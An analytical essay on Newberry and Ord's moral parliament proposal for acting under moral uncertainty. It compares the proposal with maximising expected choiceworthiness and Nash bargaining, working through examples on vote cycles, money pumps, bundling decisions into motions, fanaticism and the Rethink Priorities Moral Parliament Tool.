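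The dish scores below are invented for illustration, since Newberry and Ord give none. Each theory has its own scale from 0 to 10.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linguine with clams | 6 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The other three groups have 60 votes between them, but they would struggle to unite behind the curry. Without the Vertebrate Welfare delegates, it gets at most 30 votes, fewer than the pie's 40. Those delegates slightly prefer the linguine, so they would lose 0.3 in expected value by moving their 30 votes to the curry, and on this motion alone nobody can offer them anything in return.

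The Animal Welfare delegates would do better to approach the No Pork delegates, who don't mind whether Kira eats the linguine or the curry. If the No Pork delegates switch from linguine to curry, the Animal Welfare delegates' expected value rises from 2 to 3.6. But the switch leaves 40 votes for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, so the pie, which both groups like least, wins the plurality count.

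The Nash formula selects the linguine when the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome. The pie and the curry both score zero, because each leaves at least one theory with no gain. The linguine scores 6^0.4 × 10^0.3 × 2^0.1 × 10^0.2, or about 6.9, and no lottery between the dishes does better. It wins only narrowly, since if it were worth 1 on Animal Welfare instead of 2, the solution would be a lottery with about a 90% chance of linguine and a 10% chance of curry. But as long as the curry is the worst dish on Human Welfare, it can't win outright with this disagreement point, whatever the other scores are.

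The delegates wouldn't all agree to the linguine if the alternative were their lottery. If the No Pork delegates would vote for linguine in the lottery, the Human Welfare delegates would expect 7 from it, but they get only 6 from the linguine. If the No Pork delegates would vote for curry, the Animal Welfare delegates would expect 3.6 from the lottery, but they get only 2 from the linguine. No matter how the No Pork delegates divide their votes, at least one of those two groups would refuse the deal.

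Newberry and Ord also expect MEC to agree with the parliament. If MEC treats these four scales as equivalent, the linguine scores 7.6, the curry 5.7 and the pie 4, so MEC and the Nash formula both choose the linguine. Kira could still get her curry if delegates traded votes on this motion for votes on others, but the ten Animal Welfare delegates, who have the most to gain, would have few votes to offer.

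### Compromises that MEC misses

Newberry and Ord's positive argument for the parliament is that it finds compromises more easily than MEC. They imagine two options, A and B, each highly choiceworthy on one theory and "barely conscionable" on the other, and plot them on a graph with one theory's scores on each axis. Intuitively, an option fairly good on both theories would be better than either. But MEC adds up weighted scores, so the options it ranks equally lie on a straight line. No credences or exchange rate between the theories will make it choose a compromise below the line joining A and B, and they say only a narrow range of credences and exchange rates will make it choose one above the line. The parliament, by contrast, "has the tools" to find such compromises.

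When a compromise falls below the line, the delegates would do no better than MEC. Let A be worth (1, 0), B (0, 1) and the compromise (0.4, 0.4). If the two groups are equal in size, each expects 0.5 from the lottery, so both refuse the compromise. Whatever the credences, at least one group would lose by accepting an option below the line. If the first theory has credence *p*, the lottery is worth *p* to its delegates and 1 − *p* to the others. These add up to 1, while the option's values add up to less than 1.

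Delegates might accept such a compromise if they disliked risk or if their fallback was worse than the lottery. The Nash formula would also select it at equal credences if the disagreement point were (0, 0) and lotteries between options weren't allowed. Newberry and Ord assume none of these conditions, and their delegates expect a lottery.

The parliament can differ from MEC on options above the line, but it isn't always more willing to compromise. Option C, for example, is worth (0.7, 0.7). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is C whenever credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. Within the same limits, both groups of delegates would accept C over the lottery, and MEC also picks C if it equalises the range of each theory's scores. Outside those limits, the methods differ. At 80% credence in the first theory,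 MEC chooses A, while the Nash solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A.

The limits match because C is equally good on both theories. If the compromise is instead worth 0.9 on the first theory and 0.4 on the second, delegates on both sides prefer it to the lottery when credence in the first theory is between 60% and 90%, and the Nash formula gives the same limits. MEC with equalised ranges chooses it between 40% and 80%. At 85%, the parliament agrees to the compromise but MEC doesn't choose it, which Newberry and Ord say can happen. At 50%, MEC chooses the compromise, but the second theory's delegates reject it because it gives them 0.4 and the lottery gives them 0.5.

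The contrast is greater when MEC uses a common scale on which one theory's stakes are far higher. If the second theory's scores count ten times as much, MEC at equal credences gives B an expected value of 5 and C 3.85, so it chooses B. The delegates still agree on C, because their bargaining power depends on their numbers and not on the stakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the second theory's stakes really are ten times higher, and on whether such a comparison makes sense.

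## Where the procedure fails and what can be done about it

### Cycles

A moral parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect and illustrate it with three theories that each have a third of the credence.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

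If the only options are A and B, the T1 and T3 delegates vote for A, which wins with two-thirds of the votes. Between B and C, the T1 and T2 delegates vote for B, and between C and A, the T2 and T3 delegates vote for C. The parliament therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each theory does. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, and it also occurs under MFO.

Someone who follows such a parliament can end up worse off according to every theory. Suppose she has C and can pay £1 to swap it for B, and all three theories would rather she kept the pound. If the delegates care more about each swap than about the pound, two-thirds of them will approve. Two-thirds will also approve paying £1 to swap B for A, and another £1 to swap A for C, which leaves her with C again and £3 less. This trap is known as a money pump. Gustafsson and Torpman argue that the main rivals to MFT either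 fall into moral versions of it or need intertheoretic comparisons.

When delegates vote on two options at a time and make no deals, a cycle requires at least three theories, none with more than half the credence. A theory with a majority would win every vote, so the parliament would copy its ranking. Cycles are therefore a risk when a person's credence is spread fairly evenly over theories that rank the options in rotation.

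Putting A, B and C on one ballot stops the money pump. If the delegates make no deal, the votes split evenly and any of the three options is appropriate. But if C then becomes unavailable, A beats B by two to one, although the two were tied before. A single ballot is also possible only if the person knows about all three options at the start.

### Motions decided one at a time

Voting on motions separately can do harm even without a cycle. In this example, which isn't in Newberry and Ord's report, three theories have equal credence and the parliament votes on three motions. The table gives the value of passing each motion, on each theory's own scale. Rejecting a motion is worth 0.

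| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Motion 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Motion 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three pass | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each motion passes by two to one, and every theory ends up at −1. Rejecting all three would have left every theory at 0. A real lottery on each motion would do only slightly better than the majority vote, with an expected value of about −0.67 for each theory. If the delegates considered the motions together, they would all gain by agreeing to reject them.

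Newberry and Ord explain that a theory's number of delegates depends only on credence, so a vote on a single motion can't reflect that the motion is far more important than others according to one theory. This protects the parliament from fanaticism, but it also prevents delegates from conceding a minor decision in return for a major one.

MEC can't pass all three motions if the exchange rates between theories stay fixed. Whatever those rates are, the three motions together have a negative expected value, so at least one must have a negative expected value and fail.

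The procedure can fail when a theory loses heavily, by its own standards, on a motion that the winning theories consider minor. If the roles will be reversed on other upcoming motions, the parliament should consider all of these motions together.

### How large a motion should be

Kira could ask her parliament about tonight's dinner, all her dinners, or every choice she will ever face. Newberry and Ord note that broader motions leave more room for compromise and carry less risk of inconsistency, but make it harder to work out what the parliament would decide. If Kira chooses among the same three dishes every night, there are 2,187 possible plans for a week and about 206 trillion for thirty days. If only the number of times she eats each dish matters, the thirty-day figure falls to a manageable 496, but a lifetime of varied choices can't be simplified this way.

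Bundling decisions also helps only if the theories differ on which decisions matter most. Thirty identical dinners would let Kira alternate between dishes, but if each theory adds up the value of the dinners, alternating is no better on any theory than a lottery with the same proportions. The gains from trade come from combining dinner with a different kind of decision, such as her charitable giving.

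Narrow motions can lead to a sequence of decisions that is worse on every theory than another available sequence. A single motion covering a whole life avoids this, but it would be "intractably complex" and offer little or no practical guidance. This complexity is a serious problem for Newberry and Ord, because one of their arguments for the parliament is that people may find it easier to use than MEC, even if MEC is the better account of what makes a choice appropriate.

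Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options, the kind that papers on moral uncertainty usually describe. This is reasonable advice about when to think hard, but it doesn't help decide whether two such decisions belong in one motion or two.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much can depend on that. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She has 50% credence each in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell below lists an option's choiceworthiness on total utilitarianism first, then on common-sense morality.

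| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, and strongly favours donating to reduce extinction risk over helping the homeless. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. With each theory's worst Pareto-efficient outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution depends on whether Jenny treats these choices as one decision or two. If she treats them as one, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she treats them separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories and a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and helps the homeless, a bad outcome on both theories.

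In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the outcome can also depend on how the agenda is drawn up. Suppose Jenny has 51% credence in utilitarianism and 49% in common-sense morality. If she holds two separate votes, the utilitarian delegates win both, and she kills someone. If she combines them into one vote, the utilitarian delegates expect only 0.2 from the lottery and the others expect −0.2, so both sides accept the compromise worth 9, and she kills no one.

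Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable theory should give much the same answer under many different ways of dividing up a situation, because nobody can work with a model of their whole life and there is no special reason to prefer any one smaller model. MEC does this if the theories share a fixed scale and the choices are independent according to every theory. But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that versions of MEC that rescale theories to give them equal influence have a similar problem.

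### Plans a person can decide on now

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that motions have a natural size. A theory of appropriate action is for someone deciding what to do, so her options should be the plans she can decide on at that moment. They call this decisionism. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations now, so they all belong in one motion, and she should let two die and fund work on extinction risk. She can't settle the rest of her life in one decision, so decisionism rules out the unworkable lifelong motion.

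Newberry and Ord don't define what it means to be able to decide on a plan, and they describe themselves as only "cautiously optimistic". Under their proposal, two people with the same credences and choices could have different appropriate options because one can keep a longer plan in mind.

Choices spread over time are a bigger difficulty. If the three motions in the earlier example come up years apart and nobody foresees the later ones, the person can't decide on them together. Under decisionism, each is then a separate choice, and all three pass.

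Even a plan that she can foresee may not last. In Gustafsson's two-stage case, a person has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. Before she reads it, the best plan on each theory is to go up, the riskier option, only if the argument supports that theory. This plan is worth 4.6 on the theory itself and 2.8 on its rival, so a lottery between the two plans has an expected value of 3.7 on each theory. Going down whatever the argument says is worth 4 on both, so the delegates agree to it.

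Then the person hears the argument, and the theory it supports now has 60 delegates, who would rather go up. If the parliament meets again, they win. The agreement survives only if she sticks to her original plan even though her credences have changed, a policy known as resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that she would be ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to give one earlier moment such authority. A deal between delegates is some reason to keep to the earlier plan, since one side may already have made its concession. But it is hard to see why an earlier parliament should permanently bind one whose seats have changed.

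Decisionism therefore works for Jenny, who foresees both of her choices and has stable credences. It improves on common sense by requiring her to combine the choices. But it doesn't solve the problem of dominated sequences for someone who faces unforeseen choices or changes her mind. Newberry and Ord mention that a practical version of the parliament would need rules about when to repeal earlier policies, but they don't propose any.

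### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as "almost a necessary price" for avoiding fanaticism. They cite a result from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) illustrates this result with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks attractive because it multiplies the reward by ten for a tiny extra risk. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

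Any way of evaluating these offers has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if, for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain benefit.
- It is timid if a tiny drop in the probability of some benefit can't be outweighed by any increase in its size.
- It is intransitive if each trade can be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first.

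If a view isn't timid, a chain of trades leads from a certainty to a minute chance, with each trade an improvement. If the view is also transitive, the minute chance is better than the certainty, so the view is reckless.

The parliament avoids recklessness by being intransitive. The following example, which neither work gives, shows this by replacing the probabilities with credences. Option 0 is worth 1 on all of a person's theories. Option 1 is worth 10 on theories with 99.9% of her credence and nothing on the rest. Option 2 is worth 100 on 99.9% of that 99.9% and nothing on the rest, and so on. In a vote between neighbouring options, 99.9% of the delegates with a preference choose the later one. But fewer than half of all the delegates see any value in option 693, so it loses to option 0.

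MEC can't produce such a cycle because it gives each option a single score. With a fixed scale, it also avoids dominated sequences. Newberry and Ord say these considerations push people towards MEC despite its fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this consequence is hard to avoid within expected utility theory. Suppose that you and each of your theories rank risky options by expected utility, and that you prefer whatever is better on some theory and no worse on any other. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If even one theory places no upper limit on value, neither does the sum, and you must be reckless however little credence you have in that theory. The proof needs no prior comparison of value between theories. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this result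 could be treated as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

Newberry and Ord suggest in a footnote that the alternative, timidity, may be worth exploring. Beckstead and Thomas object that timidity can make the best action depend on events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can influence. But recklessness also has strange results, since with weak further assumptions it implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any finite benefit. A civilisation might therefore keep using its resources to search for an infinite benefit, even though it was almost certain that none was possible and could have built a utopia instead.

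Bargaining can also produce fanatical results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution can follow a theory with very low credence if failing to reach a deal would be disastrous for the other side. Suppose that, according to a theory with 99% credence, option A is 1 point better than option B, and no deal is 100 points worse than B. If the 1% theory favours B and ranks no deal exactly level with A, the Nash solution is to choose B with certainty. This can't happen if the fallback is Newberry and Ord's lottery, which already gives A a 99% chance.

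### Which parliament

Newberry and Ord's other objection to their own proposal is that political theory has no agreed model of a good parliament, whereas MEC can rely on expected utility theory, the standard account of decisions under factual uncertainty. A complete account of the moral parliament might require solving the problem of ideal governance. They consider this a challenge but not "a knock-out blow".

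The Moral Parliament Tool, an online simulation by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows how much depends on the choice of rules. Users assign delegates to worldviews, which combine moral theories with attitudes to risk. The tool scores charitable projects on each worldview, then applies a method the user selects. In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities based the delegates loosely on a 2019 survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. The delegates chose among nine hypothetical projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

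| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| MFT | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of projects from different areas |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest mix of projects |

The same thing happens when the choice is only among farmed animals. When each worldview has the same number of delegates, ranked-choice voting gives the money to shrimp. Maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum score across worldviews, gives it all to chickens. The Moral Marketplace divides it among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects, and Nash bargaining moves the fish money to the other three.

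These simulations can't show which method is right, and Rethink Priorities found it hard to agree on the scores for worldviews and projects. The published comparison also leaves out proportional chances voting. But the recommendations changed with the method even though the delegates and projects stayed the same, so "do what your moral parliament decides" is usable advice only if it comes with a set of rules. A person could also be uncertain about the rules, and putting them to a vote would require a rule for that vote. MEC has a similar problem, since its answers depend on exchange rates between theories, and Gustafsson thinks those rates are arbitrary.

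### Gaps in the report

Some of this would be easier to assess if Newberry and Ord had said what a good method must do. They announce three topics for further discussion: a common framework, relaxing the assumptions of decision theory, and shared desiderata for solutions to moral uncertainty. They discuss only the first two, though their conclusion says they sketched all three. The omission matters because Beckstead's result means that no method can have every feature one might want. Without a ranking of those features, it is unclear why a method should accept a cycle in order to avoid fanaticism.

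Newberry and Ord also list Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 paper in their references but don't discuss it. That paper contains a formal model of bargaining between theories. It also presents Jenny's case, a concrete example of the dilemma about the size of motions, which Newberry and Ord describe only in general terms.
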